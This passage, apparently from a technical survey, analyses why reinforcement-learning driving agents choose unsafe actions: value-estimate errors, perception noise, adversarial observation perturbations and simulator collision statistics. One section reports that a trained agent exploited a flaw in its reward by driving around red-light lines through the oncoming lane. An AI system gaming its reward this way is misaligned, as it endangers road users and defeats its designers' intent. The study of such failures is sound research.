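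More training does not necessarily remove the remaining error. According to *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), updates early in training improve the estimates even if the approximation is poor, because the estimates are still far from the true values. As the estimates get closer to those values, the same approximation error can outweigh the improvement from each update. The learning curve may then level off with nothing visibly wrong. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning can converge to suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

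### What double Q-learning corrects

Double Q-learning trains two sets of Q-values, one to pick the next action and one to value it. If their errors are independent, the second set is as likely to underrate the chosen action as to overrate it, so the upward bias among equally good actions disappears. Double DQN, the version that Ford used, uses an older copy of the same network as the second set. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested it on 49 Atari games. Its values were much closer than DQN's to the returns the agents earned, and the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human level.

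Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation, because the older copy of the network shares many of the current network's errors. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to training two sets of Q-values that learn from each other. They compared the values each agent predicted with the returns it then collected. Double DQN still overestimated, and two sets of Q-values that shared most of one network did so slightly less. Two fully separate networks overestimated far less and usually underestimated. Both new versions beat Double DQN overall across 57 games.

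Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the lower overestimation may not have caused the higher scores. Making the two sets more independent also made learning less reliable. The separate networks did badly in a few games, and when each trained on its own store of experiences, they performed worse in nearly all of the 11 games studied more closely. Ford's agent probably still overestimated some values, but it is unknown whether this led to any unsafe choices.

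*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes other remedies, which average several older copies of the network or use the lowest estimate from an ensemble of networks. The spread within an ensemble can also be used to estimate the approximation error. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead changes the learning rule so that the best action's value exceeds the others' by a wider margin, which also improved play on Atari games. None of these methods makes the approximation exact. Double Q-learning, for example, corrects the bias from picking the highest estimate but not errors from missing data.

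### Why dangerous states have the worst estimates

Dangerous states are rare in the training data, and they become rarer as the agent improves. The store of past experiences usually keeps only the most recent ones, so crashes from early training eventually drop out. If one record in 100,000 shows a particular kind of near-crash, and the algorithm trains on random batches of 32, the size used in the Atari studies, such a record appears about once every 3,100 batches.

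Training a network on batches that don't include a particular scene still shifts its output for that scene, a side effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls churn. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that a handful of updates can change the greedy action in a large fraction of states in a typical Atari setup. If an update makes the agent choose the wrong action in a common scene, new records of that scene soon correct the error, but in a rare scene it may last for thousands of updates. Whether the finished agent brakes in a rare scene could therefore depend on exactly when training stopped.

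A more flexible network does not necessarily reduce approximation error. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to values that were exactly correct at a few sampled states. The errors were largest where the samples were far apart. A more flexible curve passed through every sample but had larger errors between them.

Q-values also change abruptly near a collision. At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 13.4 m/s, immediate hard braking keeps the cars 0.4 m apart. At 13.5 m/s they collide on the fourth step, and the true Q-value of hard braking drops from 0 to −73. A standard neural network's output is continuous and cannot jump like this, so right beside the drop it must be wrong by about 36 points or more on at least one side. The Q-value of ordinary braking has the same drop at 12 m/s, the closing speed in the running example. If the network overestimates that value by about 36 points,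 hard braking loses half of its 73-point lead. That alone would not reverse the choice, but it leaves much less room for other errors.

In real traffic, uncertainty about other drivers turns the drop in value into a steep slope. A network can fit a steep slope with enough data there, but that data is scarce. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that learning can also suffer when the gap in value between the best and second-best actions varies greatly across states.

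According to that paper, minimizing squared error may produce errors of similar size everywhere, although margins can differ by orders of magnitude between states. Errors of similar size would affect lane choice on an open road more than emergency braking, where the margins are large. Emergency braking is still at risk because sparse data and abrupt changes in value make the errors there large too. None of these works measured a driving agent's Q-values near a collision, so this explanation is an inference from how the methods work.

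Several remedies give dangerous states more weight. Ford's collision buffer did this by putting rejected actions into every training batch. Prioritized replay samples records more often when the network's error on them is large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that this method can focus too heavily on noisy records and outliers. Thrun and Schwartz suggested training the network to give low values wherever data is sparse, which would make unfamiliar situations look worse instead of better.

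### Policies that choose at random

Agents trained with PPO or SAC can also choose unsafe actions by chance if they keep sampling from their action probabilities after training. The usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities never gives an action zero probability. Training lowers the probability of an action that turns out badly, but does so more slowly as the agent tries that action less often. Suppose a car makes one decision per second, spends 20 seconds of every hour in dangerous scenes, and has a 0.1% probability of choosing an unsafe action at each decision in those scenes. It then has about a 2% chance per hour of choosing the unsafe action at least once.

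When an agent samples its acceleration from a bell curve, its chance of choosing an unsafe action depends on the spread as well as the mean. In the running example, a policy with a mean deceleration of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² has a 2.3% chance of braking at 2 m/s² or less, which is too weak to prevent the crash. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the chance is about 0.003%.

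Engineers can avoid failures caused by random sampling by always using the policy's most probable action, or the mean action, so that only residual failures remain. Researchers sometimes keep a little randomness even in tests. Nagarajan and colleagues evaluated their game agents with 0.1% random actions. At that rate, a car that chose an action once a second would take an average of 3.6 random actions per hour.

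### From a rate per decision to a rate per hour

A failure rate that looks negligible per decision can be substantial over an hour of driving. An agent that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unsafe, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action in an hour is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 3.5%.

That is one unsafe action every 28 hours on average. If the agent makes four decisions per second at the same rate per decision, the chance of at least one unsafe action in an hour rises to about 13%. Not every unsafe action ends in a crash.

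Unsafe choices are unlikely to be independent, because a greedy agent always makes the same choice in the same scene and one second of traffic closely resembles the next. If unsafe choices come in runs of ten, the same rate per decision gives about a 0.36% chance per hour of meeting such a run. The average number of unsafe choices is unchanged, but they fall in fewer hours. The rate also varies with the road, because a junction that regularly produces a badly fitted scene will cause the same failure repeatedly.

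Testing for such a rate takes a long time. If an agent's decisions are independent, it would have to make about 300,000 of them without an unsafe choice to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 100,000. At one decision per second, that is 83 hours of driving, in traffic representative of what the car will face.

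## Mathematical results on perception error and the choice of action

The 2ε condition from the previous section does not cover perception error, because it compares actions in the scene the network receives rather than the actual scene on the road. The harm from a perception error depends on the kind of error, how long it lasts, and how close the true scene is to one with a different best action.

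### Kinds of perception error

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues) divides perception errors into wrong detections, wrong classes, wrong measurements, and changes in any of these over time. For the choice of a maneuver, it helps to divide them by their effect. In the running example, with a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 12 m/s, only immediate hard braking prevents a collision.

| Kind of error | What perception reports | Effect on the choice |
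|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Values that vary around 30 m and 12 m/s | The choice can change from one decision to the next |
| Constant bias | A gap that is always 5 m too long | The car brakes late every time |
| Delay of half a second | A gap of 36 m, which was correct half a second ago | The car brakes late, and more so the faster it is closing |
| Missed object | An empty lane | The agent accelerates |
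| Invented object | A stopped car where there is none | The car brakes for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |
| Swapped identities | The speed of a car in the next lane | The agent acts on the wrong closing speed |

Swapped identities can cause speed errors because tracking software often estimates speed by matching an object's positions across frames. If it confuses two cars 3 m apart in frames taken 0.1 s apart, the apparent jump corresponds to 30 m/s. Trackers smooth out such jumps, which makes the error smaller but spreads it over several frames.

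Reducing one kind of error can increase another. Suppose each position has a random error of 0.2 m. A speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart then has noise of 2.8 m/s. Using frames a full second apart cuts this to 0.28 m/s, but the result is the average speed over the past second. If the car ahead has spent that second braking at 4 m/s², the estimate understates the closing speed by 2 m/s. (Radar avoids the problem by measuring speed directly.)

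Missed and invented objects also have different consequences. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the peak braking it requires and an invented one by how much speed the car loses because of it. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. Standard perception scores count errors without regard to such differences. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier work from Piazzoni's group, argues that such scores cannot show whether perception is good enough for safe decisions.

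### Errors that last

When the car ahead is 40 m away and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the agent accelerates if that car disappears from the object list for one second, but hard braking still prevents a collision once the car reappears. If the car disappears for two seconds, the agent accelerates twice and nothing can prevent the collision.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a similar case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker continues to track the car through short gaps in detection and loses it only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses, for a total of 14 in a row, lead to a crash.

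Suppose the detector misses the car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in 14 consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁴, or 1 in 100 trillion. Now suppose that after a miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time, perhaps because of lingering glare. The detector can still miss the car in 10% of frames overall, but the chance of missing it in all 14 is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of runs when the lead car disappeared for more than 0.4 s.

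Piazzoni and colleagues build this persistence into their perception error model, which replaces the sensors and perception software in a simulator. For each simulated object, the model randomly decides whether perception detects it, with a probability that depends on whether it was detected in the previous frame. If the object is detected, the model multiplies its true distance by a random factor and adds a random error to its direction. Both are drawn from normal distributions that need not be centered on the error-free value, so the model covers bias as well as scatter. It has seven parameters, with separate values for each zone around the car and each of four levels of visibility. The researchers fitted these parameters by running the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each.

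This model produces no false detections, because it generates reports only from real objects. It also draws position errors in successive frames independently around their mean, although real position errors may persist across frames, as misses do.

In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine a similar chain of misses with random measurement noise and apply the resulting model to adaptive cruise control. They prove that the average squared deviation from the desired state stays bounded under a certain condition. A conventional controller that meets this condition can still crash during a rare, long miss, because the guarantee only limits the average deviation.

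### How often noise changes the action

Suppose that braking has a higher Q-value than maintaining speed by a margin of 0.1, and that this margin falls by 0.05 for every m/s by which perception understates the closing speed. The Q-values are exact for whatever scene perception reports. If perception understates the closing speed by e, the agent compares the two actions with a margin of

0.1 − 0.05 × e,

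and it stops braking when e exceeds 0.1 / 0.05, or 2 m/s. If the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability of this is

Φ(−2 / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Noise of 2 m/s puts the threshold one standard deviation away, and the action changes 16% of the time. Noise of 0.5 m/s puts it four standard deviations away, and the action changes about 3 times in 100,000. Cutting the noise to a quarter therefore makes the change about 5,000 times rarer.

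The lower figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If perception also understates the closing speed by a constant 1 m/s, the threshold is two standard deviations away and the rate rises about 700-fold, to 2.3%. Occasional bad readings also raise the rate. If one reading in 100 comes from a faulty match with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and the rest are as accurate as before, the action changes about 0.35% of the time.

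Averaging readings helps much less when their errors are correlated, and it does not reduce a constant bias. With a single reading that has noise of 2 m/s, the error changes the action 16% of the time. Averaging 16 independent readings cuts the noise to 0.5 m/s and the rate to 3 in 100,000. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the average still has noise of about 1.6 m/s, and the action changes 10% of the time.

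Noise in several inputs adds up. Ford's agent receives 24 numbers about other cars. If the margin depended equally strongly on 12 of them, each with independent noise of 0.5 in its own unit, the combined effect would be √12, or about 3.5, times as large as that of noise in one input. The action would then change 12% of the time.

A straight line approximates Q-values reasonably well where they change smoothly, but not near a collision. At a gap of 30 m, the value of ordinary braking drops abruptly at a closing speed of 12 m/s. Suppose the true closing speed is exactly 12 m/s and the reward slightly favors gentler braking. An agent with exact Q-values then brakes too gently whenever the perceived speed is below 12 m/s. With unbiased noise, this happens half the time, however small the noise is. Better sensors only narrow the range of true speeds at which this error can occur.

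Hard braking leads by 73 points in the true scene, but that margin gives no protection here. A large margin protects against errors in the Q-values, but against errors in the input only if the same action is also best in the neighboring scenes.

### Choosing for a range of possible scenes

The agent in this example treats the reported scene as the true one. It would do better to consider every scene that could have produced the report. Suppose the gap is 30 m, and the closing speed has an 80% chance of being 10 m/s and a 20% chance of being 12 m/s. A collision loses the agent 100 points as before, but maintaining speed now earns 2 points and ordinary braking earns 1. From the next second on, the agent brakes hard if it has to.

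| Action now | Value at 10 m/s (80%) | Value at 12 m/s (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | 2 | −79 | −14.2 |
| Brake | 1 | −72 | −13.6 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maintaining speed is the best of these actions in the most likely scene but the worst on average. It would be the best on average only if the probability of 12 m/s were below about 2.5%.

The mathematical framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds observations to the usual states, actions and rewards, along with the probability of each observation in each state. The agent cannot tell the state from one observation, so its best action can depend on everything it has observed and done. A belief state summarizes this history as a probability for each possible state. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation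 Perturbations*, give the standard rule for updating it:

new belief in s′ ∝ (probability of the observation in s′) × Σ (probability of moving from s to s′ × old belief in s),

where the sum runs over all earlier states s, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

In the example, the agent initially assigns a 20% probability to a true speed of 12 m/s. Suppose the true speed does not change and the next reading is 12 m/s. With noise of 2 m/s, this reading is only 1.65 times as likely at a true speed of 12 m/s as at 10 m/s, so the probability rises to 29%. With noise of 0.5 m/s, it rises to 99.9%. However, the update's accuracy depends on the agent's model of the sensor. If that model treats persistent errors as independent, five repetitions of the same wrong reading will make the agent almost certain of the wrong scene.

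The table's averages assume that the agent will know the true scene from the next step on. This shortcut, known as QMDP, ignores the value of information an action would reveal, such as what the agent could see by creeping forward at a blind junction. Kraske and colleagues mention that the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu uses QMDP. No algorithm can find the exact best policy for every POMDP.

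A common substitute is to give the network several past observations. In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) gave their junction agent the last five, from which a network can estimate what other drivers intend. They chose this over a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, because it is simpler to build and train. Five frames can reveal a sudden jump in position, but not a bias that is the same in all five or a car that perception missed in all five. Ford's agent receives only the current frame, so it cannot detect even a jump.

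*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses a recurrent network to compare each report with a vehicle's earlier motion, estimate whether the report is faulty, and reconstruct the likely true values. The method relies on real cars moving smoothly, so a fault that also changes smoothly would be harder to detect.

Kraske and colleagues also ask how wrong the sensor model can be before a given policy's value falls below a chosen limit. The worst-case value cannot rise as the permitted deviation grows, so their algorithm finds the largest tolerable deviation by repeatedly halving the search interval. They treat fixed deviations, such as those from a miscalibrated camera, separately from those that vary with the history. The tolerance for varying deviations cannot exceed the tolerance for fixed ones, because a fixed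 deviation is a special case of a varying one.

### The worst error within a permitted range

A POMDP needs a probability for every observation, and engineers may not know these probabilities. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a worst case. In its state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary that knows the agent's policy takes the true state s and shows the agent a state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), chosen to minimize the agent's return. B(s) might contain every scene in which each measurement is within a given tolerance of its true value. The agent acts on ŝ, while traffic continues from s.

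This worst case does much more harm than random noise of the same size. In the example where the margin depends on 12 inputs, errors of 0.17 in every input, all in the harmful direction, change the action. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.17 would change it only about 3 times in 10,000. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated two-legged walker, random perturbations reduced an ordinary agent's score from 4,620 to 4,480, while the strongest attack of the same size reduced it to 914.

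For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem in which the adversary is the agent. Finding the best policy against an adversary is harder, and such a policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues construct a task with three states and two actions, in which the right action in each state earns 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is best without an adversary earns 100. The adversary can present any state as any other, so it can make this policy choose wrongly every time and earn 0. Choosing at random earns 50 with or without the adversary. Always choosing the first action earns 100 when starting from two of the states and 0 when starting from the third, and no policy does best from all three.

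They also prove a limit on how much return a given policy π can lose. With V(s) as its return from state s without the adversary and Ṽ(s) as its return under the worst adversary, their theorem states:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

α = 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × max |R(s, a, s′)|.

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy assigns to the same set of actions in the two states. R is the reward. The theorem assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state, follows a fixed rule and stays within B(s). It therefore covers a bias in perception, but not a case where perception misses an object because it missed it a moment ago, unless the state includes that history.

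A greedy agent puts all its probability on one action, so D_TV is 1 if the perturbation changes that action and 0 otherwise. The bound is therefore α if a permitted perturbation can change the action in even one state, and zero if none can. At a discount factor of 0.9, α is 182 times the largest reward, or 18,200 points in the running example. The agent can lose at most 100 points there, so a bound of α provides no useful information.

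Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the constant is incorrect and replace it with

2 × max |R| / (1 − γ)².

The 2020 proof adds two terms and omits a division by 1 − γ in one of them. Correcting this raises the factor from 182 to 200 at a discount factor of 0.9. In a small example, an agent earns 1 point per step, and perturbed inputs give it a 0.1% chance per step of an irreversible mistake, after which it loses 1 point per step. Its return falls by 0.198, which exceeds the original formula's maximum of 0.182 but is within the corrected maximum of 0.2.

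Andam and colleagues also replace the maximum over all states with an average over the states that the unperturbed agent visits. This change matters more for a greedy agent. If a permitted error can change the agent's action in one of every 100,000 visited states, weighted by discounting, the limit in the running example falls from 20,000 points to 0.2. But like any limit on average return, it can hide a rare crash.

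Zhang and colleagues considered only policies without memory when they studied whether a best policy exists. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that remembers earlier observations can sometimes detect a pattern in the adversary's deception. The paper proves that even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. It also gives an algorithm that computes a nearly optimal policy for a given starting distribution, tested on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead.

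Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. If no permitted perturbation leads to a state with a different best action, the ordinary best policy is also the best one under attack. They show that exceptions occur only close to states where two actions tie or where Q-values jump, and they consider such states rare in complex tasks. This is less reassuring for driving, because a car encounters these exceptions every time it approaches slower traffic and passes from scenes where it should maintain speed to scenes where it should brake.

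The permitted set has also become more realistic. Zhang and colleagues used the same tolerance for every normalized input, which suits pixels better than a mixture of distances and speeds. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) tests policies with non-uniform sets instead. Later methods can also guarantee a minimum return, which Zhang and colleagues considered impossible in most tasks. These methods add random noise to the policy's input, which limits how much a small perturbation can change its behavior. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends this approach to measures of return that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

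### When both errors occur

In practice the Q-values for the reported scene are also inexact, which can reduce the margin by up to 2ε on top of the reduction from perception error. The agent can therefore choose wrongly only if

(change in margin per unit of input error) × (input error) + 2ε ≥ true margin.

In the earlier example, the margin is 0.1 and falls by 0.05 per m/s of speed error. With noise of 0.5 m/s and an ε of 0.04, the two kinds of error can be compared. With accurate perception, the network always chooses correctly in this scene, because 2ε is 0.08, which is less than the margin. With exact Q-values, noise changes the action 3 times in 100,000. If both errors are present and the value errors favor the wrong action as much as they can, only 0.02 of the margin is left. A speed error of 0.4 m/s is then enough to change the action, which happens 21% of the time. Eliminating either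 error would prevent nearly all of these wrong choices, so it makes little sense to ask what share of them each error caused.

Noise can also increase ε itself. If each of Ford's 24 inputs about other cars is off by one standard deviation, the reported scene is √24, or about 4.9, standard deviations away from the true one. Scenes from a simulator with accurate perception follow rules that noisy reports break. For example, cars never overlap, and a shrinking gap between successive frames always comes with a positive closing speed. A network trained only on accurate scenes has little or no data on scenes that break these rules, so its errors there are likely to be large.

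Li and colleagues prove that a small average error in the Q-values does not guarantee protection against an adversary. In a task they construct, a network can choose wrongly in only a tiny share of states, yet almost every state can have a misleading input close to it. For example, if a network chooses wrongly in 100 evenly spaced intervals on a scale from 0 to 1, each 0.00001 wide, the intervals cover only 0.1% of the scale, but every point is within about 0.005 of one. A small maximum error rules this out in their task, because the network then chooses wrongly only near the true boundary between two actions. Training usually minimizes an average error, not the maximum.

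Random noise would rarely push a reading into such slivers. If the noise is wide compared with the spacing between them, a noisy reading lands in one about 0.1% of the time, as often as an accurate reading does. The theorem therefore explains why trained agents are so vulnerable to deliberate attacks, but it does not show that ordinary sensor noise is equally dangerous.

### What training with noise gains and costs

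Adding realistic noise during training teaches the network the average value of each action over the scenes that could have produced a given report. The last column of the table above shows these averages, and hard braking has the highest value. The agent also trains on reports that no accurate simulator would produce.

Training with noise makes the agent more cautious than necessary when perception is accurate. In the example, an agent that learned to brake hard will do so even if its sensors improve, and it scores 2 points less than it could each time the true closing speed is 10 m/s. The training noise has to resemble the real errors. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, the agent learns that a wrong reading is usually followed by a correct one within a second, and it will undervalue early braking when real errors persist. The noise also removes the convergence guarantee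 of tabular Q-learning, because the next observation depends on more than the current observation and action.

Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training if a permitted perturbation could change the agent's action. They tested this on Atari games, with each pixel's brightness altered by at most 1/255. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an ordinary deep Q-network scored 21 normally and −21 under attack, while the network trained with the penalty scored 21 in both cases. Attacking half the frames during training, without the penalty, lowered the normal Pong score to 10 and left the score under attack at −21. In Freeway, the penalty raised the score under attack from 0 to 30 but lowered the normal score from 34 to 30.

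Robustness does not always reduce normal performance. Without an attack, a simulated humanoid robot scored about 5,270 with ordinary training and more than 6,400 with the penalty. The penalty's weight controls the balance between robustness and normal performance. Researchers usually set it by trial and error, but Andam and colleagues adjust it during training, raising it when the policy is not robust enough and lowering it otherwise.

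For driving, the main difficulty is choosing which errors to train on. Shi and colleagues argue that random faults are mostly too small to matter, so an agent may train on many of them without encountering a critical one. They train a second network to find the most disruptive errors within a fixed range. They also warn that an agent that distrusts its observations too much will drive so cautiously that it holds up traffic.

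In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) train an adversary that plans a sequence of perturbations and receives a reward only for causing a collision. An adversary trained to minimize the driving agent's reward may only make the ride slow or uncomfortable. Fan and colleagues caution that, during adversarial training, the agent may mistake perturbed scenes for accurate ones and fail to learn to drive safely in normal conditions. They therefore limit how much the agent's actions may differ between the accurate and perturbed versions of a scene, and separately limit its collision risk when its observations are accurate.

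## Simulation experiments with perfect and with noisy perception

A simulator can give an agent the exact position and speed of surrounding cars, which rules out perception error as a cause of collisions. Researchers can then add noise to the same trained agent's input and measure how much the collision rate rises. The test without noise does not isolate approximation error, however, because collisions can also come from unavoidable situations, a poorly chosen reward or too little training.

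### Collision rates in replayed traffic

In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simulator that replays real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded in San Francisco and Phoenix. In each run, the agent takes over one recorded car for eight seconds and chooses a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second. It receives exact data on the eight nearest objects, the nearest traffic lights, the road boundaries and its route. The other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does. They trained the best agent with SAC in 36 hours on one graphics processor.

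In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used self-play, in which one policy controls all the moving cars and learns from their encounters. They trained two networks with PPO on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the system. They tested both on the Waymo recordings, but a standard car-following model controlled the other cars, so those cars braked when the agent got in their way. For comparison, they give the results of GigaFlow, a self-play system that Apple researchers published in 2025.

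| Driver | Type | Other cars | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | Human | Replayed | 0.56% |
| V-Max, SAC | Reinforcement learning | Replayed | 1.74% |
| V-Max, PPO | Reinforcement learning | Replayed | 7.81% |
| PDM | Handwritten rules | Replayed | 4.70% |
| Behavior cloning | Imitation of human driving | Replayed | 13.14% |
| Recorded human | Human | React | 0.61% |
| Tartu, Transformer | Reinforcement learning | React | 2.20% |
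| Tartu, Deep Sets | Reinforcement learning | React | 4.32% |
| GigaFlow | Reinforcement learning | React | 0.43% |

Charraut and colleagues put most of their tuning effort into SAC, and they suspect this explains their PPO agent's poor result. The difference between those two rows is therefore not good evidence about which algorithm is better.

A collision rate of 1.74% per eight-second run amounts to one collision in about eight minutes of driving. GigaFlow's 0.43% amounts to one in about 31 minutes, or 19 km at an assumed average speed of 10 m/s. In a long self-play test, GigaFlow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometers between collisions or road departures, which makes the system look more than 100,000 times safer than it does in the eight-second runs. Errors in the recordings inflate the collision rate in those runs, and in self-play the other cars behave as the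 agent learned to expect.

### Collisions that the agent could not avoid

The recorded human drivers collide in 0.56% of the runs, but these crashes did not really happen. Charraut and colleagues attribute them to errors in the data. An agent that takes a different path can apparently avoid some of these false collisions, since GigaFlow collides less often than the recorded drivers do. Subtracting 0.56 from the SAC agent's 1.74% therefore would not give the rate of collisions the agent itself caused.

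Replayed traffic also causes collisions. If the agent drives more slowly than the human did, the recorded car behind may hit it. *V-Max* therefore also reports at-fault collisions, which exclude unavoidable incidents such as being hit from behind. Counting only these lowers the SAC agent's rate from 1.74% to 1.17%, and that of PDM, the rule-based planner, from 4.70% to 1.11%. The learned agent looks much safer than the planner only when all collisions are counted. Data errors affect the at-fault count too, since it includes collisions attributed to the recorded human drivers in 0.49% of runs.

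Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures from their Waymo test, including collisions and road departures. In 20%, another vehicle appeared directly in front of the agent's car or inside it. The agent hit the road edge in 32%, usually by driving too close to it or by turning away so sharply that the rear of the car struck it. In 14%, a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the agent ran into it. The agent left too little room while passing in 13% and moved into another vehicle's lane in 11%.

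They also tested the agents in CARLA, a simulator with three-dimensional towns. Their Transformer agent had 15 collisions with other vehicles. In five of these, the agent's last action was probably not the cause: in three, another car hit the agent from behind, in one, a car drove into oncoming traffic, and in one, the cars were already touching when the run began. The other ten were five sideswipes, three collisions while the agent was passing in the oncoming lane, and two failures to yield at a four-way stop.

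### Rewards that make collisions worthwhile

An agent with exact Q-values will still accept some risk of a collision if the reward favors it. In *V-Max*, a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, while each tenth of a second of progress earns 0.2 points. The penalty therefore equals the reward for half a second of progress, and most of the reward lost in a crash is what the agent would have earned by continuing.

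Charraut and colleagues trained the same network with three rewards. The agent trained only with penalties for collisions, road departures and running red lights collided in 2.21% of runs. Adding the progress reward lowered this to 1.76%, and adding further terms for speed and comfort raised it to 2.47%. The penalties-only agent collided more often than the one with the progress reward even though it drove cautiously, covering 79% of the human driver's distance.

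The Tartu reward penalizes collisions more heavily relative to progress. At the setting Sisask and colleagues used for testing, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points, as much as the agent gains by reaching eight waypoints in about 40 seconds of driving. Their agents still collided more often than the best *V-Max* agent, so a larger penalty does not guarantee safer driving.

During training, Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision weight between 0 and 1, so some cars were barely penalized for crashing. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1, although only 19% of pairs would include such a car if the weights were independent. Many of these crashes may reflect what the reward encouraged rather than a misjudgment by the network.

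The Tartu agent also exploited a mistake in the reward. The simulator represents each traffic light as a colored line across the lane entering the junction and penalizes the agent for crossing the line on red. In about 16% of 110 red-light violations in CARLA, the agent drove around the line in the oncoming lane. The reward does not penalize this dangerous maneuver, so better Q-values would not discourage it.

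Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoPark*, measured how reward weights affect the behavior of a single trained network. Their agent parks a car among other moving cars, and it receives the weights for reaching its parking space and for avoiding collisions as inputs. With exact perception, it collided in 2.0% of attempts at the most cautious setting, 4.1% at the default and 8.7% at the most aggressive. Its success rates were 75.3%, 84.7% and 89.1%, respectively.

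### Success rates and collision rates

Some studies report how often an agent completes its route, which can differ greatly from how often it avoids collisions. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with PPO to choose an acceleration and a sideways position on the road. A conventional planner turns these into a path for the next second. The agent receives an exact top-down view of the road and traffic, including where vehicles were up to 1.5 seconds earlier.

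Lim and colleagues compared PlanRL with CaRL, another PPO agent, which learns from a simpler reward based mainly on route completion. On 76 routes in CARLA, PlanRL succeeded 67% of the time and CaRL 39%. But PlanRL hit other vehicles 0.31 times per kilometer and CaRL 0.27 times, a difference smaller than PlanRL's variation between repeated tests. CaRL succeeded less often largely because it got stuck more, 1.44 times per kilometer compared with 0.04 for PlanRL.

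The comparison also mixes decision-making with vehicle control, because a network can choose a suitable maneuver and still crash if the car responds differently than it did in training. Lim and colleagues tested CaRL's published network, which was trained with a different car model and version of CARLA, and caution that the test may not be entirely fair. Similarly, Sisask and colleagues' agents made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variation in how strongly the car responds to steering and acceleration commands.

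A simple runtime check, an emergency-braking rule, reduced PlanRL's rate of vehicle collisions on the same routes from 0.31 to 0.14 per kilometer, which suggests that many of its collisions were avoidable. The rate fell by the same amount for Roach, the earlier agent that Lim and colleagues built on. However, the rule also reduced PlanRL's average route completion from 99% to 93%.

Even in one simulator, an agent's collision rate depends strongly on the road. In two of its training towns, both with dense traffic, PlanRL without the check hit other vehicles 0.09 and 0.58 times per kilometer.

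### Networks and training data

In the *V-Max* experiments, Charraut and colleagues tested how much the network's design matters by changing only the part that processes the scene and keeping the learning algorithm, reward and training data the same. The agent collided in 25.13% of runs when it had no separate processing for roads, traffic and other kinds of input, and in 9.24% when a simple network handled each kind separately. Four designs based on attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of each object, had collision rates between 1.76% and 2.70%.

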